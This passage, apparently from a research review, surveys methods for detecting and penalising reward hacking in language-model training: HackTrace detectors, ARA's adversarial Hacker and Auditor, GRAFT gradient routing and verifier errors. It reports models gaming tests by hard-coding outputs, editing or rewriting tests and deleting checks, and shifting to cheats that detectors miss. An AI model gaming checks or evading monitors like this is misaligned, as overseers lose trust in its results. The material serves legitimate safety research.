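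The detector uses numbers already computed during code generation, so scoring an answer adds about 3 milliseconds, compared with about 26 to generate one more token. Jiang and colleagues compared the detector with a self-report probe, which needs an extra run of the model on the finished files, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes". The probe classifies the model's internal state at the end of that answer. This takes about 31 milliseconds.

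The self-report probe was slightly more accurate than MultiMax, with an AUC of 0.993 compared with 0.987. Combining several state-based detectors with simple features of the finished files raised the AUC to 0.997. MultiMax can also score an unfinished answer, and its AUC was already 0.917 halfway through the final turn.

### Cheating at different penalty weights

In the penalty experiment, each answer earned the reward:

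R − λψ

R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the detector's score, between 0 and 1. Training used GRPO for 120 steps, each with eight answers to one problem. Every 20 steps, the model attempted 60 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each passing answer involved cheating.

The model could not edit the tests, but its prompt permitted shortcuts. The only goal it gave was to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and it counted printing the expected outputs as success. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 trajectories contained a shortcut. The experiment therefore tests a penalty against strong encouragement to cheat, and its cheating rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The prompt mattered less when the model could edit the tests. In that version, 19.5% of trajectories still contained shortcuts without the words "by any means necessary".

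Some runs trained on 200 problems with correct visible tests. Others trained on a mixed set, which also included versions of the same problems whose visible tests had a wrong expected output, so that only a shortcut could pass them. The held-out problems all had correct tests. Each row of the table is an average over steps 20 to 120 of 8 to 16 runs.

| λ | Training problems | Detector | Cheating, as a share of passing answers | Honest passes, as a share of all answers |
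|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct tests | None | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| 0 | Mixed | None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | Mixed | Attention | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | Mixed | Attention | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 2 | Correct tests | Attention | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| 2 | Correct tests | MultiMax | 3.0% | 31.5% |
| 10 | Correct tests | Attention | 4.7% | 28.7% |
| 10 | Correct tests | MultiMax | 1.5% | 30.8% |
| 10 | Mixed | Attention | 2.7% | 27.4% |
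| 10 | Mixed | MultiMax | 1.4% | 29.5% |

A penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 had almost no effect on cheating, while weights of 2 and 10 nearly eliminated it. The training problems also changed between λ = 1 and λ = 2, so comparing those two weights doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But the three weights tested on the mixed problems show the same trend.

With the stronger penalties, honest passes were more than three times as common as without a penalty. Much of this difference probably arose because the unpenalised model lost skill. In the original dataset, before any reinforcement learning, 24.3% of read-only trajectories were honest passes, though on a different mix of problems. An honest pass is not always a correct program. With λ at 2 or 10, only 16% to 19% of all answers were honest passes that also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

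Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a MultiMax detector fitted to that model's own states. In four runs without a penalty, 95.9% of passing answers cheated and 3.8% of all answers were honest passes. In six runs with λ at 10, these figures were 4.0% and 37.6%, and by step 120 no passing answer on the held-out problems cheated. The detector's on-policy AUC was 0.993.

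### Why the weak penalties failed

The break-even condition from the first section accounts for most of this pattern. In the runs with λ at 0.5, the attention detector gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88, honest passes 0.02 and failing answers 0.16. The average rewards were therefore:

cheating pass: 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56

honest pass: 1 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99

failing answer: 0 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08

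An honest pass earns more than a cheating one at any positive λ, but a model that can't solve a problem honestly has to choose between cheating and failing. With these scores, cheating stops earning more than failing when:

λ > (1 − 0) / (0.88 − 0.16) = 1.39

The average for failing answers includes failed shortcuts, which should score higher than honest failures. The break-even point against an honest failure could therefore be somewhat lower, but not below 1/0.88, or about 1.14.

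Whether cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt also depends on the model's chance of solving the problem honestly. At λ = 0.5, cheating earned more on average if that chance was below about 60%. At λ = 1, the measured scores were 0.89 for a cheating pass, 0.01 for an honest pass and 0.05 for a failing answer. A cheating pass therefore earned 0.11 and a failing answer −0.05, which lowered the threshold to about 15%. On problems with a wrong visible test, no honest solution could pass, so cheating earned more at both weights.

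The self-report probe doesn't fit this account. At λ = 0.5, it gave cheating passes an average score of only 0.69, which left them a reward of 0.66, more than under the attention detector. That should have led to more cheating, but the cheating share was lower, at 52.5% compared with 81.3%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. They note that a GRPO update depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

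The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the detector's scores. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, suppressed cheating with a λ of 0.4. Their model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and the prompt prohibited opening a file that contained the target. They standardised the detector's scores within each group of 32 answers, so an answer whose score was one standard deviation above the group's average lost 0.4 points.

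The penalty is strongest when cheating is rare. If only one answer in the group involves cheating and the others all have the same lower score, that answer scores about 5.6 standard deviations above the average and loses up to 2.2 points, more than the maximum reward of 1. If half the answers involve cheating, each of them loses at most 0.4 points and each honest answer gains as much.

Without a penalty, the share of answers that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a penalty, the share fell to almost zero, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of problems without opening the file. The task suited a penalty because there was always an honest way to earn the full reward. The target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the model could learn that pattern.

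To put penalties on a common scale, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Across their experiments, higher ratios were associated with fewer runs ending in cheating or collapse (correlation −0.65). For probes, higher ratios were also associated with larger changes in the model's internal states that lowered the probe's score, but more weakly (−0.24).

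### What changed with longer training

Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs for up to 360 steps. In six runs with the attention detector and λ at 1, cheating had disappeared from passing answers by step 260, and 21.3% of all answers from then to step 360 were honest passes. With the self-report probe at the same weight, 50.9% of passing answers involved cheating.

The break-even condition doesn't predict this, since cheating should still have earned more than failing at λ = 1. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour the model still produces. If honest solutions earn more on most problems, cheating may become so rare that the model seldom tries it on the problems where it would earn more. With λ at 0.5, cheating instead rose over steps 140 to 240, to 94.8% of passing answers with the attention detector, compared with 40.9% with the self-report probe.

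At λ = 10, cheating stayed below 1% with both versions of the detector over steps 260 to 360. Honest passes fell to 24.3% of answers with the attention version and 19.9% with MultiMax, so the longer training reduced programming performance somewhat. In one of the ten runs with the attention version, the model almost stopped submitting programs, and 98% of its answers at step 360 were empty.

Empty answers were a much bigger problem with the self-report probe than with the attention detector. Late in the first 120 steps, the probe's penalty for an honest solution that passed the tests averaged 1.99 points, although passing earned only 1 point. The attention detector's penalty averaged 0.05 points. Both detectors usually scored honest code low, but a λ of 10 turned the probe's average score of about 0.2 into a penalty larger than the reward. The share of empty answers under the probe rose from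 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360.

The probe in those runs was trained before the missing failed shortcuts were added to the labels. After Jiang and colleagues retrained it on the completed labels, it no longer caused this collapse. Over steps 260 to 360, 26.2% of answers were honest passes, and only 0.5% of passing answers were cheats. The missing labels probably contributed to the large penalties on honest code.

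Both versions of HackTrace generally remained accurate as the policy changed. With λ at 10 and correct tests, MultiMax's AUC on passing answers from the current policy was 0.999 in the first 20 steps and 0.94 in steps 61 to 120. The later figure is uncertain because only 36 of the passing answers in those steps involved cheating. But a detector that used only the text of the files lost accuracy when it served as the penalty.

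### New prompts, shortcuts and environments

The prompts encouraged the shortcuts in the dataset, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the detectors on answers to the neutral prompt. Without retraining, MultiMax had an AUC of 0.995 in the read-only version. At a cut-off with a 1% false-alarm rate on the main test data, it caught 73% of the shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of honest answers. The test contained only 37 shortcuts, but there was no sign that the detector had merely learned to recognise the permissive prompt.

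The HackTrace experiments tested classifiers on new kinds of violation by removing one kind of shortcut at a time from the positive training examples. The table gives MultiMax's AUC on each removed kind.

| Kind of shortcut | AUC with all kinds in training | AUC with this kind removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Special-casing | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Editing the tests | 0.968 | 0.764 |

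Hard-coding and special-casing both put visible test cases into the program, so the training examples for one are much like those for the other. Editing the tests leaves different evidence in a different file. A detector trained only on the read-only version, where the model could not edit the tests, had an AUC of 0.818 for test editing.

Transfer in the opposite direction depended on how the detector combined its token scores. When trained only on the version with editable tests, the MultiMax detector had an AUC of 0.959 on the read-only version, but the attention detector had 0.671.

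The ranking reversed in a new environment, where the task was to write a single short function and there was no test file to edit. Without further training, the attention detector had an AUC of 0.917 and MultiMax had 0.634. Qwen3.5-4B had written the code, and the detectors scored the states that Qwen3-8B computed when processing it. The honest and cheating answers also came largely from different training runs, so other differences between those runs could have affected the AUCs. MultiMax had done better in cross-validation on the original data, so cross-validation did not predict its poor transfer to this environment.

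In the new environment, MultiMax had a low AUC and also gave shortcuts very low scores, averaging 0.018 compared with 0.001 for honest answers. If honest failures scored as low as those honest answers, the break-even λ would be 1/0.017, or about 59, and cheating would have earned more reward than honest failure even under the strongest penalty in the training experiments. Jiang and colleagues measured only detection in these transfer tests and did not train a new policy with the transferred detectors.

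Fel and colleagues tested whether a policy trained with a penalty behaves differently on another task, rather than whether the detector still works there. They gave their models chess puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move, with no further training. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After training on the number task without a penalty, it opened the file in 99% of attempts. Models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles honestly. In both tasks, the violation was opening a file that the model had been told to leave alone, so the result doesn't show whether the models would also avoid other ways of cheating.

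## A detector retrained against a policy that seeks its errors

The detectors in the programming experiments learned from cheating that models had already produced. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a method published in February 2026, instead trains a language model to produce reward hacking that the detector misses. This model, the Hacker, is rewarded for answers that a reward model scores highly and that the detector, the Auditor, accepts as genuinely good. The Hacker and the Auditor train against each other, and the Auditor then guides the ordinary training of a separate policy.

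### What the Hacker and the Auditor optimise

The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and its answer. It outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer's high score is deserved, so a low A signals a suspected violation. Its training loss is −log A for a genuine answer and −log(1 − A) for an exploit. A second, contrastive loss term moves the Auditor's representations of genuine answers closer together and away from those of exploits. Removing this term lowered the Auditor's average AUC from 0.82 to 0.76.

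The Hacker maximises:

R + λ log A

R is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5, so an answer with an A of 0.19 loses 0.83 points, while one with an A of 0.82 loses 0.10. A KL penalty also keeps the Hacker close to its starting point.

A truly good answer also scores well on this objective, so not everything the Hacker writes is an exploit. ARA reports a "verified exploit yield" of 0.71, which fell to 0.44 when the Hacker was trained on the second-stage reward. The paper suggests that this reward drew the Hacker towards ordinary good answers.

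### How the Auditor changes the reward

In the second stage, a policy trains on the reward:

R × A^γ

The exponent γ sets how severely a low A reduces the reward. It was 2 or 3 in the main experiments, and a γ of 0 gives ordinary training. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.82 and 0.19. With γ at 2, a genuine answer with these average scores gets a reward of 0.61, and an exploit gets 0.03.

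Multiplication treats false alarms differently from subtraction. In the first section's example, a λ large enough to deter the second forbidden shortcut also made standing still better than a wrongly flagged permitted route. If A is 1 minus the violation score and γ is 2, the rewards are:

| Behaviour | Task reward | A | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut | 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
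| Second forbidden shortcut | 10 | 0.7 | 4.90 |
| Permitted route | 7 | 0.9 | 5.67 |
| Permitted route, false alarm | 7 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The permitted route now earns the most, and even with a false alarm it earns more than standing still. This works only if rewards are positive. Multiplying a negative reward by a small number brings it closer to zero, so flagging an answer would raise its reward.

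*Right in the Right Way* compares adding a discriminator's score to the test result with multiplying the two, using a number puzzle in which the model could alter its own tests. When the scores were added, an answer that cheated could still earn a positive reward. Multiplying them drove that reward towards zero once the discriminator detected the cheating. On a bug-fixing task, where the discriminator's score favoured small edits, the choice made little difference.

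ARA's published settings for the second stage list no further Auditor updates, so the Auditor appears to be frozen by then. Its protection therefore depends on whether the Hacker has already found the kinds of exploit that the new policy will find.

### Results on three kinds of reward hacking

The developers tested ARA on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, with three runs per setting. The first task measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. The second measured whether summaries grew longer without improving, and the third measured how often programs exploited visible tests instead of solving the problem. GPT-4 judged the programs, and hidden tests checked whether they worked.

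The baselines included ordinary reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. Two others were ODIN, which separates length from quality in the reward model, and InFoRM, which filters out information irrelevant to the task. Another baseline averaged several reward models, and the last discarded answers with unusually high rewards.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length, tokens | Programs exploiting tests | Problems solved |
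|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| No safeguard | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| ODIN | 51.6% | 63.4 | 195 | 42.1% | 33.5% |
| InFoRM | 47.2% | 62.1 | 208 | 39.8% | 33.1% |
| Several reward models | 52.8% | 64.6 | 224 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Discarding high rewards | 55.1% | 50.3 | 241 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
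| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

ARA had the least reward hacking of any reinforcement learning method on every task, without losing helpfulness or programming skill. Sycophancy and length returned almost to their starting levels, but programs still exploited the tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

None of these baselines used a detector trained on examples of hacking, so the table doesn't show how much the Hacker contributed. Varying λ, the weight on fooling the Auditor, gives better evidence. In a later version of the paper, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised ARA's rate of test exploitation from 18.4% to 29.6%. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the rate to 17.5%, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 38.4% to 35.8%. Training the Hacker with more weight on fooling the Auditor therefore seems to produce a better Auditor, up to a point.

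### Keeping the two networks in balance

Joint training can fail if either network learns much faster than the other. Suppose the Auditor becomes so accurate that one of the policy's answers has an A of 0.001 and a slightly more convincing one has 0.002. With γ at 2, both rewards are almost zero, so they barely help the policy learn which answer was better. The Hacker's logarithm preserves more of the difference, but if the Auditor rejects every answer equally, the Hacker can't learn from its scores either.

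*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a discriminator that received only a few updates per round barely learned. In a traffic simulation, its loss stayed near 1.4, about what it would get by scoring every example 0.5. More updates helped there, but in two other simulations, training the discriminator for too long slowed convergence and hardly improved its loss.

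#### Scheduled and gated updates

The simplest remedy is to train each network on a fixed schedule. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone led it to repeat a few safe chords, so they added a reward from a discriminator trained on real chord sequences. For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates.

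After that, the discriminator trained only when the policy was succeeding, meaning that the policy's reward from the discriminator, −log(1 − D), had averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. Otherwise the discriminator stayed frozen while the policy caught up. D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a sequence is real, so a reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The resulting model played more varied chords without losing harmony. Twelve musicians rated it significantly higher than an earlier system, trained mainly for harmony, on speed of adaptation and on their own sense of control.

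ARA uses the same ratio and 200-step warm-up, then gates updates at an evasion threshold of 0.5. *Right in the Right Way* trains the discriminator alone for a 20-step warm-up, then updates it only when it classifies less than 80% of the latest batch correctly.

The right ratio of discriminator updates to policy updates depends on the task. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes several discriminator updates for every policy update, because a single one left the discriminator too far behind the policy. The paper also clips the rewards so that one extreme score can't cause a large change in the policy.

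#### A buffer of earlier cases

ARA stores 1,000 examples in a replay buffer to keep the Auditor from forgetting older violations. Exploits that the Hacker has abandoned can therefore stay in the training data for a while. Intrinsic fear, the danger classifier for game-playing agents, kept its violations permanently.

*Right in the Right Way* trains its discriminator on batches drawn half from the newest answers and half from a random sample of everything the policy has produced so far, counting only answers that passed the tests. The discriminator therefore adapts to new behaviour while still training on some of the old, although any one early failure becomes less likely to remain in the sample as training goes on.

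#### A slowly moving copy

Even a well-timed update can change the Auditor's scores abruptly. ARA therefore also maintains a copy of the Auditor whose weights follow the original slowly:

new copy = ρ × old copy + (1 − ρ) × current Auditor

With ρ at 0.995, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way to the Auditor's current weights. If the Auditor changed once and then stayed the same, the copy would need about 138 updates to get halfway to the new weights. Updating the copy gradually gives the Hacker a steadier target, but if the copy moves too slowly, the Hacker would be training against an outdated detector.

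The developers varied each of these settings separately. The table gives the percentage of programs that exploited the tests after the second stage, with the setting's value in brackets.

| Setting | Lower value | Default | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker updates per Auditor update | 24.1% (3) | 18.4% (5) | 22.2% (10) |
| Warm-up steps | 25.5% (0) | 18.4% (200) | 19.0% (400) |
| Threshold for gated updates | 22.8% (0.4) | 18.4% (0.5) | 21.0% (0.7) |
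| Examples in the buffer | 25.0% (250) | 18.4% (1,000) | 18.1% (2,000) |
| ρ | 21.5% (0.990) | 18.4% (0.995) | 18.9% (0.999) |

Changing the ratio in either direction worsened the results, as expected from the balance problem. With only three Hacker updates per Auditor update, the Auditor trained more often but ended up less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.82. The Hacker may have had too little time between updates to find new mistakes. No single setting was critical, since even the worst result in the table was well below InFoRM's 39.8%.

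### Transfer between kinds of hacking

The developers also trained an Auditor on one kind of reward hacking and tested it on the others. The table gives the AUCs.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Test exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Test exploitation | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other well, but detected test exploitation only slightly better than chance. The reward model's representations of sycophantic and overlong answers largely overlapped, while those of test exploitation formed a separate cluster.

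Training policies with the transferred Auditors gave a similar result. An Auditor trained on sycophancy kept summaries to 178 tokens, close to the 162 with one trained on length. The same Auditor reduced test exploitation from 61.3% to 48.2%, which the developers count as meaningful transfer. But an ordinary KL penalty reduced it to 48.5%, and ARA's second stage also includes a KL penalty, so the Auditor may have contributed little. An Auditor trained on length reduced it only to 51.6%, a worse result than the ordinary KL penalty gave.

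Hacking itself spread more easily across tasks. When a Hacker was trained only to exploit tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. ARA trained on all three tasks together had rates of 39.2% for sycophancy and 21.4% for test exploitation, close to those of the specialised versions. Including every known kind of hacking in the training data therefore seems safer than relying on transfer.

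### A discriminator that rewards past successes

Joint training can also use a classifier to attract the policy towards good behaviour. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *DIRECT*, proposed discriminative reward co-training, which stores the policy's own highest-scoring attempts in a buffer. A discriminator learns to tell these from the policy's current attempts, and the policy trains on:

χD + (1 − χ)r

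D is high when an attempt resembles the stored ones, r is the ordinary reward, and χ sets how the two are mixed. Better attempts replace worse ones in the buffer, so the stored attempts improve during training. This makes the balance problem harder, because a discriminator that learns too quickly can converge on mediocre early attempts as the standard for success.

Altmann and colleagues tested the method on a grid where an agent had to reach a target without touching lava. When the agent received a reward at every step, it took about 350,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 200,000 for PPO, a standard algorithm. When the reward came only at the end of an attempt, they set χ to 1, so the policy received only the discriminator's score. The agent then learned to reach the target without touching lava in all eight runs, while PPO reached the target in only about half of its runs.

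When the researchers moved the lava to block the usual path, none of the trained policies adapted immediately. After further training, the policies with a discriminator found the target and again avoided the lava.

These agents avoided lava because touching it lost them 50 points, which kept attempts that touched lava out of the buffer. If a forbidden shortcut earned the highest score instead, the buffer would fill with examples of it, and the discriminator would reward the agent for taking the shortcut. An ARA-style penalty is meant for this situation, but its labels must come from something other than the reward.

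### Where the new labels come from

Searching for the Auditor's errors produces candidate violations, which still have to be checked. If the verified yield of 0.71 is the share of the Hacker's answers that are real exploits, labelling all of them as exploits would mislabel 29%. In each round, Safe RLHF paid crowdworkers to label new answers before refitting its cost model.

On mathematical problems, a program can do some of the labelling by comparing final answers with a reference. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program to retrain a reward model alongside the policy. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 answers the program accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers, often because of unusual formatting. The answers it accepts are therefore reliable positive examples, but those it rejects can't be assumed to be wrong.

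Hong and colleagues create negative examples by having another language model rewrite correct solutions to reach wrong answers, then checking that the program rejects each rewritten solution. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with a frozen reward model. But because the negative examples come from the rewriting model, they may not resemble the errors the policy has learned to exploit.

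A discriminator doesn't need this labelling because it treats the demonstrations as correct. In the number puzzle from *Right in the Right Way*, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as the model's own behaviour. The rate was more than 96% for models trained on the same demonstrations and then on the flawed tests with a KL penalty.

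However, 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. An ideal discriminator scores each type of answer as d/(d + p), where d is that type's share of the demonstrations and p is its share of the policy's answers. If the policy cheats 1% of the time, a cheating answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91, and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or 0.48. The ideal score would therefore favour cheating until the policy cheated 10% of the time. The trained policy cheated less than this predicts, but the discriminator had no labels marking cheating as wrong.

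More retraining doesn't correct an error that recurs in the labels. Suppose the policy finds a new kind of violation, and the labeller recognises only 30% of the examples and marks the rest as genuine. If the Auditor can't tell the recognised examples from the missed ones, the score A that best fits these labels is 0.7. With γ at 2, the violation keeps 49% of its reward, and more examples with the same labelling errors only bring A closer to 0.7.

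## Violations the classifier cannot detect

If the labeller in the last example recognised none of the new violations instead of 30%, the policy would still receive the full reward for them, and retraining the classifier would not change that. Such gaps are hard to avoid because labels cover only violations that somebody has thought of or come across.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in seven reinforcement learning environments, six of which they built. In each, a detector catches some ways of cheating but never others. When they penalised the detected ways, the policies learned the undetected ones. They then tested a method that keeps the detector's output out of the reward.

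### A number puzzle with three ways to cheat

The largest of these experiments trained Qwen3-8B in an environment from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, it can reach 98 by adding 44, 19 and 35. The prompt contains a solution file and a test file, and the model returns both. It earns the full reward if its solution passes the test it returned, so it can earn the reward for a wrong solution by rewriting the test. Researchers can still check the arithmetic themselves, so they can measure exactly how often the model earns the reward without solving the puzzle.

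The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes. It can also delete the check that each number is used once, or change the puzzle in the solution file to an easier one. Ward and colleagues designed their detector to flag every always-passing test and nothing else, so it missed the other two methods.

After initial fine-tuning, the model cheated in 4.7% of its answers. It used an always-passing test in 2.0% and deleted the check in 1.6%. Reinforcement learning without a safeguard then led it to use always-passing tests in most answers. In two of the three runs, its ability to solve the puzzles honestly also fell far below its starting level.

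Penalizing flagged answers eliminated the always-passing tests, but the model now deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

A developer with only this detector would see no sign of a problem. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models, other than those from their own method, by reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating, which such a developer could measure. The top-ranked model came from the penalty runs and cheated in 28% of its answers.

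### Why a larger penalty does not help

In one of the six smaller environments, SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, answers questions about everyday objects. If the question is about colour, the model earns an extra 0.1 points for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". This bonus stands in for a flaw in the reward. The detector flags all of these words except "indeed". The table shows the rewards with a penalty of 10 points.

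| Answer | Reward before penalty | Flagged | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

The detector gives the first and third answers the same score, so no penalty is large enough to reach break-even. Training with the penalty led the model to consistently say "indeed".

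The other small environments had similar blind spots. In one, the model earned extra reward for copying out a list instead of sorting it, and the detector missed copies with commas between the numbers. Before training, between 0.2% and 6.4% of answers contained cheating that the detector could not catch, depending on the environment. After training, such cheating was common on average across the six environments, whether the researchers penalised flagged answers or screened them out.

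Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and detectors for which penalties would fail like this. Their results show how cheating can shift from detected to undetected forms, but not how often that happens in practice.

### Sending the updates elsewhere

Their alternative is GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It adapts an earlier technique, which *Gradient Routing* illustrates with children's stories: updates from stories about trees go only into designated neurons, and deleting those neurons afterwards should remove what the model learned about trees. GRAFT does the same with detected cheating:

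1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. In Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters.
2. The model answers the prompts with both adapters switched on. It earns the ordinary reward, with no penalty for flagged answers.
3. An unflagged answer updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
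4. Alongside this, the model practises with only the retain adapter switched on, in an "anchor" environment that offers no way to cheat. For the number puzzle, Ward and colleagues used LeetCode programming problems.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 3 keeps the detector from acting as a hidden penalty. The two adapters are the same size, so blocking one roughly halves the effect of an update. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheating less than unflagged cheating, which would again push the policy toward the unflagged kind.

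GRAFT also leaves flagged answers out of the average that GRPO uses. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a puzzle are flagged and score 1 point each, while 4 of the other 8 are correct and score 1, and 4 are wrong and score 0. The average over all 16 is 0.75, so a correct answer is only 0.25 above it and a wrong one is 0.75 below. The retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Without the flagged answers, the average is 0.5, and correct and wrong answers are equally far from it.

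### Results on the puzzle and on other tasks

During training, the model with both adapters used tests that always pass in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%, below the rate before reinforcement learning. The model also solved more puzzles when it had no way to cheat. Ward and colleagues report an average gain of roughly 16 percentage points, although the rates in their appendix, 79.2% and 60.2%, differ by 19 points.

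In a control experiment, the researchers used every answer to update both adapters and still deleted one adapter at the end. The resulting model solved as many puzzles but cheated in about 22% of its answers, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

They also tried the trained models on two other sets of programming problems, with no further training. The prompts again contained a solution file and a test file that the model could edit. The table gives the share of answers that involved any cheating.

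| Training | Number puzzle | HumanEval problems | LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No safeguard | Most answers | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalty | About 26% | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the penalised models cheated mostly by writing the expected answers into the program, a method they could not have practised on the number puzzle. This suggests that they had learned a broader tendency to cheat and that the penalty had removed only one form of it. The figure is imprecise because it averages three runs that differed widely.

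### Why undetected cheating did not take over

GRAFT does nothing to stop an undetected violation from updating the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it works anyway.

One possible explanation is that a model that can already earn the reward with always-passing tests has less to gain from discovering a second way to cheat. This fits the number puzzle, where undetectable cheating never became common during training. It can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the small environments the model cheated undetectably throughout training and still stopped once the forget adapter was removed.

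If undetected cheating has something in common with detected cheating, the forget adapter may also make it more likely. Answers that cheat in undetected ways then cause smaller updates, because the model already gives them a higher probability. Finally, those updates may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already contains. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for these last two reasons as limited.

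Both require the detected cheating to resemble the undetected kind, and it doesn't always. In a small environment about addition, the detector flagged "indeed" and missed the other three words. When the researchers reversed this, so that the detector flagged those three words and missed "indeed", the GRAFT-trained model cheated about 60% of the time.

### What GRAFT costs

GRAFT needs about as much computation per answer as ordinary training with adapters of the same total size. Its larger drawback is that honest answers also update the forget adapter, so deleting it can remove useful skills. GRAFT models often did worse at the task than models trained with a penalty. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the model cheated on every prompt, so there were no honest answers to reinforce, and a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT.

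An anchor environment without loopholes may also be hard to find. On the number puzzle, leaving out the anchor made no significant difference. In the six small environments, the researchers used the original task with a penalty as the anchor. When they left out this anchor, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method than GRAFT. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable or even required, and remove the instruction afterwards. This worked as well as GRAFT when only half the puzzles allowed cheating, but less well when all of them did.

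GRAFT also lets the model keep cheating during training. This is harmless in a number puzzle but would be unacceptable for the robot arms and other physical systems for which researchers designed action filters.

Ward and colleagues also tested the method without reinforcement learning, by training Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT version never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated in about 30% of attempts. Without that prompt, the differences were unclear. Because the labelled recordings were chosen at random, the labels did not systematically miss any type of cheating. The test used one training run per method.

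### How an imperfect checker rewards errors

Once a penalty has eliminated every violation the classifier can detect, honest success and undetected cheating earn the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this situation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, using a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

In the main experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits according to a rule and return the resulting 12 digits. The checker tested only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong somewhere earlier, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model had already been fine-tuned on correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

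Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs, and again from a different starting mixture, where the share of correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. The hint made cheating unusually easy, so the speed of the change is weak evidence of how fast it would happen on ordinary tasks.

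### The condition for cheating to grow

Moya and colleagues also derive when the share of errors among accepted answers will rise. They assume a checker that never changes and training that follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For correct answers, let the vector g be the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make such answers more likely (the gradient of the log of their probability). Let h and n be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. The share q grows exactly when:

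(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

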